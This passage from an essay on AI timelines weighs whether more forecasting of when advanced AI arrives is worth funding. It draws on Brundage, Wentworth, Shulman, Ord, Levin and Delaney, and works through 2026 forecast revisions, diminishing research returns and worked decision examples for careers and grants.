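Brundage has since changed his mind about the value of forecasting. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he wrote that most policymakers will not act unless they think a situation is urgent, and pointed to the many warnings about pandemic preparedness before COVID. If AI is urgent, somebody has to make a credible case for that. He wanted researchers to measure AI capabilities, extrapolate the trends and analyse the likely effects of policies, and he saw "a huge opportunity" for non-profits to do more of this.

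Brundage changed his mind mainly about persuasion. In 2022, he thought more evidence would convince few of the remaining sceptics. By 2024, he thought good evidence, presented well, might move policymakers. He still believed many policies made sense whatever the exact timeline. He also worried that forecasting could become very rigorous while policy stayed slow, so he planned to work on communicating the pace of progress as well as forecasting it. He gave no example of a forecast that had led to a policy, so his new position is a judgment about what officials need, with little direct evidence that forecasts provide it.

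Two months later, Brundage's *Time's Up for AI Policy* used a short timeline in this way. It said AI was almost certain to exceed human performance in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years, and called for much stronger regulation and security by the end of 2025. Brundage wrote that the evidence was "now all in the open" and that there was no time for thousands more papers. On this view, the most useful forecasting work would explain existing evidence to people who have not absorbed it. A funder could agree with Brundage's later position and still decline to pay for a more precise estimate of the date.

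### Forecasts go out of date

Forecasts about AI can become obsolete within months, unlike results in mathematics, which stay true. Three months after publishing its model, the AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

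The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two new methods to the model, but the dates became only slightly earlier. The original method relied on METR's task-length measurements. One new method used AI companies' revenue, and the other used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, since the same people chose the assumptions for each method and, as they acknowledge, may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

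A sceptic could reasonably call this an example of diminishing returns, since a lot of new modelling barely changed the forecast. A defender could reply that nobody knew the result beforehand, and that the work could have shown the earlier date to be badly wrong.

The simplest version of the uplift method also shows where further effort might still be useful. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when AI reached the milestone. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes only the starting value.

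| Uplift at the time of the update | Where the figure comes from | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |

Neither extreme is reliable. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part in the study, while Anthropic's staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them. The difference between the two figures changes the answer by about two and a half years, so an experiment that accurately measured how much AI helps now could improve the forecast much more than another month of discussing them. This fits part of Emrik's argument, since forecasters may soon learn all they can from existing evidence. It also means returns can rise again when somebody collects better data.

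New data will not always make forecasters more certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected another year of evidence to reduce its uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could grow if progress looked slower than expected, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found seven important new pieces of evidence less decisive than they first appeared. Four major questions remained open, including why AI does so much better on clearly defined tasks than on messy real-world ones.

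Some of the remaining uncertainty may be impossible to remove. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly estimates that if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI forecaster might give it 54% to 62% on average. The essay suggests that there may be more room for improvement on some questions about AI. For example, whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 could depend mostly on facts about AI and economics that a good enough forecaster could work out, and much less on chance.

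Judgmental forecasting could also become more useful as advanced AI gets closer. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* agreed that forecasting's record so far was not great, but expected important questions to become easier to state precisely and to depend less on long chains of abstract reasoning. For example, whether a particular safety test will detect a particular behaviour next year is a question forecasters can answer more usefully than whether AI will be safe in 2050.

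Forecasts need regular updates, but this justifies maintaining a small forecasting team more than greatly expanding one. If each quarter's update replaces the last, a funder has to keep paying for updates but does not need ten groups to make the same one. More discussion of timelines can also do harm. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandoned promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spent months looking for faster projects that turned out to be worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, even though their original projects would have produced some benefits before then and AI might well have arrived later.

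### Diminishing returns in safety research

Falling returns to forecasting would not by themselves justify moving money to safety research, because returns to safety research may be falling too. Economists have measured diminishing returns in many other kinds of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It found the same general pattern in other industries, products and firms.

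Economists often describe this pattern with an equation, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain in a survey of methods:

Growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, progress becomes harder as technology advances. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers would make progress only 41% faster.

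Erdil and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of the first effect found weakly diminishing returns. A meta-analysis of the second, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), found that returns diminish fairly strongly. This weakens Emrik's suggestion that safety research benefits from having many people search in parallel. Everyone can use a solution that one person finds, but an extra researcher adds less if others are already trying similar ideas.

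These estimates are uncertain even in fields with good records. Researchers have to decide whose work contributed to an advance and how to measure the advance. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because they could not identify all the research behind it. Erdil and colleagues found that adding a measure of research effort often does not significantly improve the equation's fit to the data. In a new field, the number of specialists can also grow much faster than the wider group doing relevant work, so the estimate may depend heavily on whom the researcher counts.

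These problems are severe in AI safety because there is no agreed measure of how much safer a year's research has made the world. Some cost-effectiveness analyses have assumed, rather than measured, logarithmic returns for roughly the first $3 billion of spending on AGI safety. If returns are logarithmic in each year's budget, the more than threefold rise in funding expected between 2025 and 2026 would cut the value of the next dollar by about two thirds.

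*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that a common explanation for diminishing returns, that researchers make the easy discoveries first, largely assumes its conclusion. If researchers can recognise the best ideas and those ideas are far better than the rest, later work will achieve less. In a young field such as alignment, researchers may not be able to tell which ideas are best, so some of the most valuable may remain unexplored. Forecasters had clearer places to start, such as surveying experts and extrapolating trends in computing power. This gives some reason to think returns fall faster in forecasting, though the argument rests on how the two fields work, not on measured returns.

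Diminishing returns in safety research also mean that moving effort from direct work to forecasting loses less output. In the earlier example, cutting direct work from 98% to 97% of all effort reduced its output by about 1%. If output instead grows with the square root of effort, the same cut reduces it by only about 0.5%, so a forecast has to improve the remaining work by only half as much to be worthwhile. The loss is probably larger when the cut removes skilled people instead of money, since skilled people seem to be scarcer.

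## How close must advanced AI be before its date changes a decision?

A forecast is useless to someone who would do the same thing whatever date it gave. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that most alignment researchers are in this position, and that the date of AGI should affect their plans only if it is very close.

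### Eighteen months and five years

Wentworth's argument starts from how long it would take to put into practice whatever idea for aligning an advanced system researchers think is best at any given time. He estimated that building it, running some basic tests and deploying it would take at most about 18 months. He thought six months was probably enough, but allowed more because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. In his view, when a competent team spends longer than 18 months on a piece of software, it has usually run into an unsolved research problem.

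If takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers still have time to look for a better idea before they start building. They should therefore work on understanding the problem, which may mean experiments and engineering as well as theory. If takeoff could come sooner, they should start building the best idea they have.

Recruitment takes longer to produce results. An organisation might hire a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study before making important progress, or an experienced person who can contribute now but has less room to improve. It also has to decide how much of its researchers' time to spend on mentoring. Wentworth thought these choices depend on the date only if AGI is less than about five years away. He thought researchers should do much the same work whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away, even though the difference may greatly affect humanity's chances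 of survival.

A commenter asked Wentworth whether he would care about timelines if it took five years to put an alignment idea into production. He said he would then care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly wouldn't care about the difference between 30 and 100. The 18-month figure is therefore one case of a more general rule, that the date affects a decision when there is a real chance that AI will arrive before the work pays off.

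Some readers thought the important delays were longer than the ones Wentworth described. One commenter argued that if AGI is less than 10 years away, researchers have probably already done most of the early theoretical work that will shape it, just as scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began experimenting. Someone starting a research career that will produce nothing for five years would then be too late to influence the result, even if they finished training before AGI arrived. For a date less than five years away, the commenter advised becoming a research engineer or getting to know the people building the systems.

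### The design of the first dangerous systems

Daniel Paleka objected that the date is closely related to what the first dangerous systems will look like. AGI that arrives within 10 years will probably resemble today's models, while AGI that arrives in 10 to 30 years may use a different basic network design. Most leading language models are transformers, and methods for interpreting transformers might fail completely on other designs. Paleka thought only the insights about superposition in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of carrying over. Superposition occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

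Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters, and thought timeline research was valuable mainly for collecting evidence about it. But he wanted forecasters to study the architecture directly. He argued that the architecture influences the date, not the reverse. He would probably accept, though, that how long the current architecture needs to take off helps determine which architecture takes off first.

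Adam Jermyn, another commenter, went further and imagined that humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips. AGI would then take much longer, for a reason unrelated to which architecture works best. But researchers would have time to invent designs that make better use of the available computing power, so information about the date would also be information about the architecture.

Wentworth's partial agreement matters because many current timeline models do estimate how long today's kind of AI needs to become advanced. The philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason to think the date and the design are related. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he notes that there were no transformers or large language models nine years earlier, so AI that arrives in 2035 could be just as unfamiliar. An interpretability researcher choosing between a tool for transformers and a more general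 theory can therefore learn something from a timeline, though a direct study of architectures might be more informative. But another commenter pointed out that good evidence from such a study about which design will take off first would also show AI companies how to improve their systems.

### Research that pays off slowly

Another objection was that some promising research produces little until researchers have worked on it for a long time. The commenter's example was defining agency, which means stating precisely what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. Other projects offer small benefits early, such as better ways of confining an AI that might give people a few extra weeks. Someone who expects AGI soon would prefer projects with early benefits, while someone who expects it in 30 years would prefer the slower research.

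Wentworth replied that good foundational research rarely has to wait so long. He expected most important progress to come from solving problems that hold up many approaches at once, which would help both short-term and long-term projects. His own work on abstraction began with theoretical questions about agents, but he thought it could also help people build interpretability tools. He doubted that work on agency was on the right path if it did not address a shared problem like this.

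Wentworth and the commenter agreed that this was one of their main disagreements. If Wentworth is right about how research progresses, researchers can choose the same problems on almost any timeline. But if some valuable problems take 15 years and produce nothing useful along the way, whether advanced AI is 10 or 30 years away matters a great deal to researchers deciding whether to start on them. Wentworth's one example, from his own work, is not enough to show that the pattern holds across the field.

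### Plans that suit any date

In his 2022 essay, Brundage made a broader claim than Wentworth's, because he was writing mostly about policy. He agreed that a date one year away would call for different actions from one 100 years away, but he thought most of the necessary work was the same within a more reasonable range. AI developers had to agree on what research to publish, assess the risks of their models more rigorously and talk to each other about safety. Companies and governments had to hire competent, well-meaning people, and serious regulation had to begin.

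Many of these actions also make sense because of existing AI. A company that learns to assess the risks of today's models gains experience it can use on later ones. People who want to warn officials about AI can show them what current systems do, without estimating when AGI will arrive.

A plan that suits every timeline can still be bad. One commenter agreed with Brundage that timelines were overrated but doubted several of his proposals, including early regulation and placing well-meaning people in AI companies. Brundage accepted that he should have separated the actions he considered good on any timeline from those that all reasonable observers would support.

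Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cared little whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was one third or two thirds. Bensinger cared even less whether the chance was 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, or 30% and 80% for the same years. Bensinger thought it took very little evidence to reach 10% by 2100, since anyone below that figure had to be over 90% confident that neither deep learning nor anything that followed it would produce AGI this century. A 10% chance may be reason enough to work on alignment, but it is not enough to decide which alignment project to choose.

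Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, made a similar case in April 2025. She thought people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that it was time to work on solutions. In her view, a plan that has to change with every small update to a forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing, while a pause, her preferred plan, would still make sense if AI progressed faster than expected. She did accept that a good timeline estimate could be useful for planning and outreach, and considered career planning one of the better reasons to think about dates.

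Several people replied with decisions that do depend on the date. One said the date affects whether the current US administration will be in charge when the most important choices come up, whether the people making them will remember anything said in 2025, and whether there is time for graduate school. Another described a campaigner choosing which American party to specialise in. If transformative AI is likely before January 2029, Republican contacts are more valuable, but for later dates the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency.

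Even the decision to campaign for a pause may depend on timing. A commenter cited an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause matters most. Elmore thought nobody could time this so precisely, and that people need years to get used to the idea of a pause. Another reply quoted research on US presidents, which found that winning votes in Congress tends to add to their influence instead of using it up. If campaigners also gain influence by using it, they should start now however far off advanced AI is, but if an early failure makes a later attempt harder, they need to know roughly when the later attempt will matter.

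Elmore's critics mostly agreed with the complaint about small updates. One thought it was worth knowing whether AI was 2, 5, 20 or many more years away, but often not worth being more precise. Another said 90% unemployment would require the same policies whether it arrived in five years or seven. These are reasons to ignore monthly changes in a forecast, but not a change from 20 years to five.

### Expensive projects and slow ones

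Shulman had already given Brundage two reasons why dates matter. Some projects could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruist funders, and whether they are worth funding depends on the probability of AGI in a given period. When a project's results will be useful only if AGI arrives within 10 years, doubling the probability of that doubles what a funder should be willing to pay for them.

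Suppose a programme costs $2 billion and would do $10 billion worth of good, but only if AGI arrives by 2030. A funder who thinks the chance of that is 15% should refuse, because the expected benefit is $1.5 billion, while one who thinks it is 30% should pay, because the expected benefit is $3 billion. Yet of the pairs of forecasts Bensinger considered, he cared least about distinguishing the pair that gave these two probabilities for 2030.

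Brundage asked for real examples. Shulman said that AI laboratories, chip production and US political campaigns could each absorb billions of dollars a year, and that the first two could absorb tens of billions. Funders also compare AI projects with expensive work on preventing pandemics, such as developing protective equipment, so the probability of AGI affects how much money pandemic work receives. Brundage replied that he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample if he were rewriting the essay. He still thought the decision to fund a preferred laboratory depended less on dates than it seemed, because the laboratory could influence norms and public attitudes even if AGI took a long time.

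When someone pointed Wentworth to Shulman's comments, he considered the idea of buying up chips or chip companies. He expected chipmakers to respond to large purchases by raising prices within months and production within about two years. If someone bought the chip companies, he expected new competitors to appear within about five years. He concluded that people would seriously consider such a plan only if AGI was about five years away or less. His answer addresses only this example, not Shulman's general point, which applies to any large project whose benefits depend on when AGI arrives. That point has become more relevant since 2022 because AI safety budgets have grown so much.

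Shulman also argued that near dates for AGI reduce the value of every slow project. If someone's median date for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that needs 30 years to take effect is less than half as important as it would otherwise be, because AGI will probably come first. This assumes that AGI makes the technology irrelevant. Some projects would lose only part of their value, and others might become more useful.

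The table compares how long different kinds of work take to pay off.

| Work | Time before it pays off | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the best current alignment idea into practice | 6 to 18 months | Wentworth |
| Training a new researcher | 3 to 5 years | Wentworth |
| Writing a book that has a real impact | About 5 years | Ord |
| Developing a slow technology | 30 years | Shulman's example |

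Wentworth and Shulman both compare the date of AGI with the time a project needs. They reach different conclusions largely because Wentworth was considering alignment research and recruitment, while Shulman was considering everything a large funder might support. The difference between 10 and 30 years may also change which problems deserve attention. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that work to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves most if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, while work on improving the future after a safe transition probably achieves most if automation takes longer than 10 years.

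### How much probability falls within the thresholds now

Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, and five years is December 2031. No two forecasters in the table below predict exactly the same event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest revision by the AI Futures Project, uses two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to what Wentworth meant by takeoff, because AI could then improve itself without human help. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

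| Forecaster | Published | Event | Within 18 months | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least 35–65% | Higher, no figure |
| Ryan Greenblatt | April 2026 and undated | Full automation of AI research and development | Under 30% | About half |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | First general AI system | A little over 25% | A little over 50% |
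| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Under 10% | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | June 2026 | AGI | No figure | Under 50% |

The 35–65% in the top row is the range of the authors' estimates for the end of 2027, so their probabilities for June 2028 must be at least as high. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Their views changed quickly. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this milestone before 2029.

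In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt, a researcher there, raised the probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt expected this automation around 2030 or 2031, and AI that outperforms all humans at their jobs around 2033. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Because Anthropic is trying to build such systems, Clark has seen evidence that outsiders have not, but also has a commercial interest in people believing the forecast.

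Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2028 and October 2036. Ord's distribution is much wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. That leaves 10% for the first three years, and less for the first 18 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the latest of the five dates, a median of 2050 for AGI, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article about whether such predictions can be scored. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI has to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. That median is compatible with a substantial chance of AGI by 2031, but it does not show how large that chance is. Older surveys also found wide disagreement.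 In 2022 and 2023, researchers asked thousands of AI scientists when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecasts gave 80% ranges from a few years to centuries.

The earliest estimates are conditional. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A researcher planning a project needs the overall probability, which includes the chance that governments or companies slow development. If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by June 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, the overall probability is 35%.

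Much of the recent shift also depends on one piece of evidence. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated in November that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues called this estimate the biggest single influence on their new forecast. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, citing trade secrets, so most readers can't check it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Forecasters who moved their dates in response to METR's estimate could therefore all be wrong for the same reason.

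Some published evidence points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. However, Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

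Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating a realistic possibility as the expected outcome, and thought a good plan had to work whether or not the milestone arrived that year, much as Elmore recommended.

### Wentworth's rule in 2026

Wentworth based his 2022 conclusion partly on his claim that most people who estimated timelines then were very confident that takeoff would not come within 18 months. That is no longer true of the forecasters in the table, so under his rule the date now matters more.

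Suppose a team can either build the best alignment idea it has or keep searching for a better one. In invented units, building is worth 10 and searching 1 if takeoff comes within 18 months, while building is worth 3 and searching 8 if it comes later. Building is then better if the probability of takeoff within 18 months is above 5/14, or about 36%.

| Probability of takeoff within 18 months | 1% | 10% | 25% | 36% | 50% | 90% |
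|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice without more information | Search | Search | Search | Either | Build | Build |
| Value of knowing for certain | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A team that gave takeoff a 1% chance in 2022 had almost nothing to gain from knowing whether it was close. If the team now gives it a 25% chance, it has 25 times as much to gain. The value of knowing would fall again if everyone became nearly certain that takeoff was close. Current estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. A team that trusts Ord should keep searching, and one that accepts a 50% chance should start building, whereas both would have been searching in 2022. Evidence showing which estimate is closer to the truth would change what one of them does.

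The 18-month figure may be out of date. Wentworth accepted in the comments that if ideas become faster to implement, the date matters only over an even shorter period. Greenblatt reports that AI can now often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check. If a team could build and test its best idea in six months, it could keep searching until takeoff was six months away. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe on that timescale. But Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier and reports that most of the AI safety community still expects such extreme risks to be a few years away. Wentworth's original advice would therefore still suit most researchers if the threshold were six months. The threshold may not have fallen that far, because it is hard to verify that an alignment method works, and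 a company still has to agree to use it.

Wentworth's rule also requires an early enough warning. Mowshowitz records that Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was around 2030 before METR's report, and it is now 2027. A team relying on that median would have thought in August that it had more than three years, and in November that it had at most 14 months. If the new date is right, the team learned about it too late to complete an 18-month project. The group's model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report. A team that wants 18 months to build something therefore can't safely wait until forecasters agree that takeoff is 18 months away.

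Recruitment depends less on these recent changes. According to Ord, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over five years, and his own cautious distribution gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A funder might have to choose between training a new researcher, who will be useful only after five years, and supporting an experienced engineer, who is useful immediately. If transformative AI would make the training worthless, the new researcher has to be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the engineer to justify the grant on Ord's estimate, and more than twice as valuable on the Metaculus estimate.

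## How should people choose when the date is uncertain?

Ord's one-in-five estimate comes from *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He argues that most people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking one. Well-informed experts still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many of these experts are also very unsure. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, had an 80% range that ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

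A single date leaves out this uncertainty. Ord thinks almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five. He would rather policymakers hear that AI might transform the world next year or six presidential terms from now.

Ord expects some ministers to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them, and others to wait for better evidence, which may come too late for anything but a crude response. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, he compared the problem to living near a volcano. If experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in 10 years or more, the town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them.

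### A book that takes five years

Ord once thought AI was too close for him to write another book. He allows five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, and wait for it to be published and have a real impact. But with only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if he ignored AI. If it would otherwise do twice as much good as his best quick project, its expected good would still be 1.6 times as much.

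This calculation assumes that all the benefits arrive in the fifth year. Suppose they are instead spread evenly between 2031 and 2038, Ord's median date. If the chance that AI has already arrived rises steadily from 20% to 50% over those years, the book keeps about 65% of its value.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose half its value, but said a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for that. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He picked this example with hindsight, and many new organisations achieve little. Still, a 20% or even 50% discount is often smaller than the difference between someone's best option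 and their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they take AI into account.

He also thinks people give too much weight to regret. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI makes irrelevant will feel foolish, but the project may still have been the best choice given what they knew when they started.

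Ord agrees that we should prepare for AI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. He thinks governments do far too little of this, but has worried that people who already work on AI risk do too much. In a January 2026 comment on the forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, he called their approach "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". By March he was less sure, and wrote only that there was a risk of this.

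### Whether to take a master's degree

The book example treats the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. Trevor Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, points out that people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it becomes transformative. They have probably made some already, and they will make others when AI first becomes able to threaten human survival. If humanity avoids that danger, they will make more about how to use what AI can do. Levin therefore suggests asking when the important decisions will happen and how much influence a person will have over them then.

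Levin's example is someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy. It makes these assumptions:

- The degree takes from January 2027 to December 2028, and the student does no policy work during that time.
- It makes the graduate 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, and makes no difference after that.
- Apart from this, the person is equally effective every year.

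If the person plans around a median date at the end of 2033, the job and the degree tie. The job gives seven years of work before transformative AI, and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven. Levin found that the degree comes out very slightly ahead if the person uses a probability distribution over dates instead of the median.

The next step is to replace the date of transformative AI with the dates of important decisions. Levin used rough figures that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The table omits the last 40% because the degree does not affect it.

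| Period | Share of importance | Job now | Degree first | Job now, if early work counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 63 | 90 |

The degree scores 63 and the job 60 if work is equally useful in every period. The last column adjusts for leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. Levin thought effort would probably achieve more if the critical decisions came early, so he counted the years before 2029 three times as heavily as 2029–2036. The job then scores 90, while the degree stays at 63 because the student does no policy work before 2029.

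Levin did not calculate how large the weight must be to change the choice. If work before 2029 has weight w, taking the job is worth 15w + 45, which equals the degree's 63 when w = 18/15, or 1.2. The person should take the job if their work would achieve just over 20% more before 2029 than later. With Levin's weight of three, the degree would have to double the graduate's yearly impact for the two options to be equal.

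The threefold weight is much less certain than this arithmetic. Levin adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and warned that it could be completely wrong. Levin thought the arguments for a higher weight were about as good as those for a lower one.

A small change in the timing of important decisions would also reverse the original result. Moving just over 2 percentage points of importance from 2029–2036 to before 2029 would make the options tie without any adjustment for leverage. So the example alone does not show that leverage matters more than dates. Which matters more depends on how much further research might change each estimate.

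Suppose the person thinks the weight is equally likely to be 3 or 1/3. The average is 1.67, which makes the job worth 70 and the degree 63. If research showed that the weight was 1/3, the job would be worth 50, and switching to the degree would gain 13. The chance of that result is one half, so settling the question is worth 6.5. Research on timing would be worth about the same if it were equally likely to lower the share of importance before 2029 to 5% or raise it to 25%.

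Researchers might learn more from a first careful estimate of leverage, meaning how much people could achieve under a given timeline, than from another estimate of the date. Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that leverage has received far less attention than the probability of different timelines. But unlike a predicted date, an estimate of leverage can't be checked against what happens, because nobody will observe how much good the same work would have done in a different decade. Research on leverage may therefore produce better arguments without ever establishing the true figure.

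### Neglectedness

Kokotajlo wrote *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020) as his own timelines were getting shorter. He suggested that AI safety might be more neglected if AI arrives soon, which would make each person's work more valuable. If AI arrives later, governments and many more researchers will have had time to start working on safety.

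The size of this effect depends on how quickly the field grows. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. If work on AI safety grew at that rate from 2027 to 2035, it would become roughly two to six times as large. With logarithmic returns, one more person's work in 2035 would be worth between a half and a sixth as much as in 2027. Levin's threefold weight falls within this two-to-sixfold range. The calculation is crude, though, because governments could start spending heavily at any time and money for AI safety has recently grown much faster than 25% a year.

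Ord also considers neglectedness a reason to do direct work now, and he thinks it can outweigh the risk that a slow project will finish too late. But some kinds of capacity building grow over time, which favors doing them instead. A researcher who trains two others this year may have helped create a much larger group by 2035, if AI leaves enough time for those two to train others.

Early scenarios are also easier to prepare for. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it's probable that today's leading companies will build it with methods similar to today's and that the American president will be the same. Ord notes that by 2035 a financial crash might have eliminated some of those companies, China might have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. Research or lobbying that depends on present conditions could then be useless, while proposals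 that seem politically impossible today might have a chance.

### How dangerous early and late AI would be

Delaney presents two opposing arguments about risk. One is that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, when society is least prepared. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, with a 5% risk. Early AI then contributes six percentage points of risk and late AI four, so early AI accounts for 60% of the total risk despite being only 20% likely.

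People who think a catastrophe is very likely may see little hope of preventing it if AI arrives early. They could achieve more by preparing for later dates, when they think success is possible.

Both arguments fit a simple model in which a small amount of extra effort changes the risk of catastrophe, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). Effort therefore makes the most difference when p is close to 50%. The table applies the model to two people with invented estimates.

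| | Risk if AI is early | Risk if AI is late | Effect of effort, early compared with late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | 4.4 times as large |
| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | One fifth as large |

The optimist and the pessimist could agree about when AI will arrive and still prepare for different dates. A better timeline forecast would not resolve their disagreement, but a better estimate of the risk in each scenario might. That estimate would also be a forecast, so some research on leverage is forecasting.

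### What can wait

People can often postpone work aimed at late AI, but not work aimed at early AI. Suppose 500 people work on AI safety until AI arrives, which is equally likely to happen in 10 years or in 20. To put equal effort into preparing for each date, they would all have to spend the first decade on the earlier date and, if AI hasn't arrived, the second on the later one. Each date would then get 5,000 person-years. If they instead split the first decade equally between the two dates and spent the second on the later one, the later date would get 7,500 person-years and the earlier one only 2,500.

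This works only when people can postpone preparing for the later date without losing much. Delaney agrees that switching from short timelines to long ones is easier than the reverse, but makes an exception for work that needs many consecutive years, such as building a community. Some international agreements may also require a long series of steps, and hiring more people in 2035 will not replace the trust that negotiators could have built since 2027.

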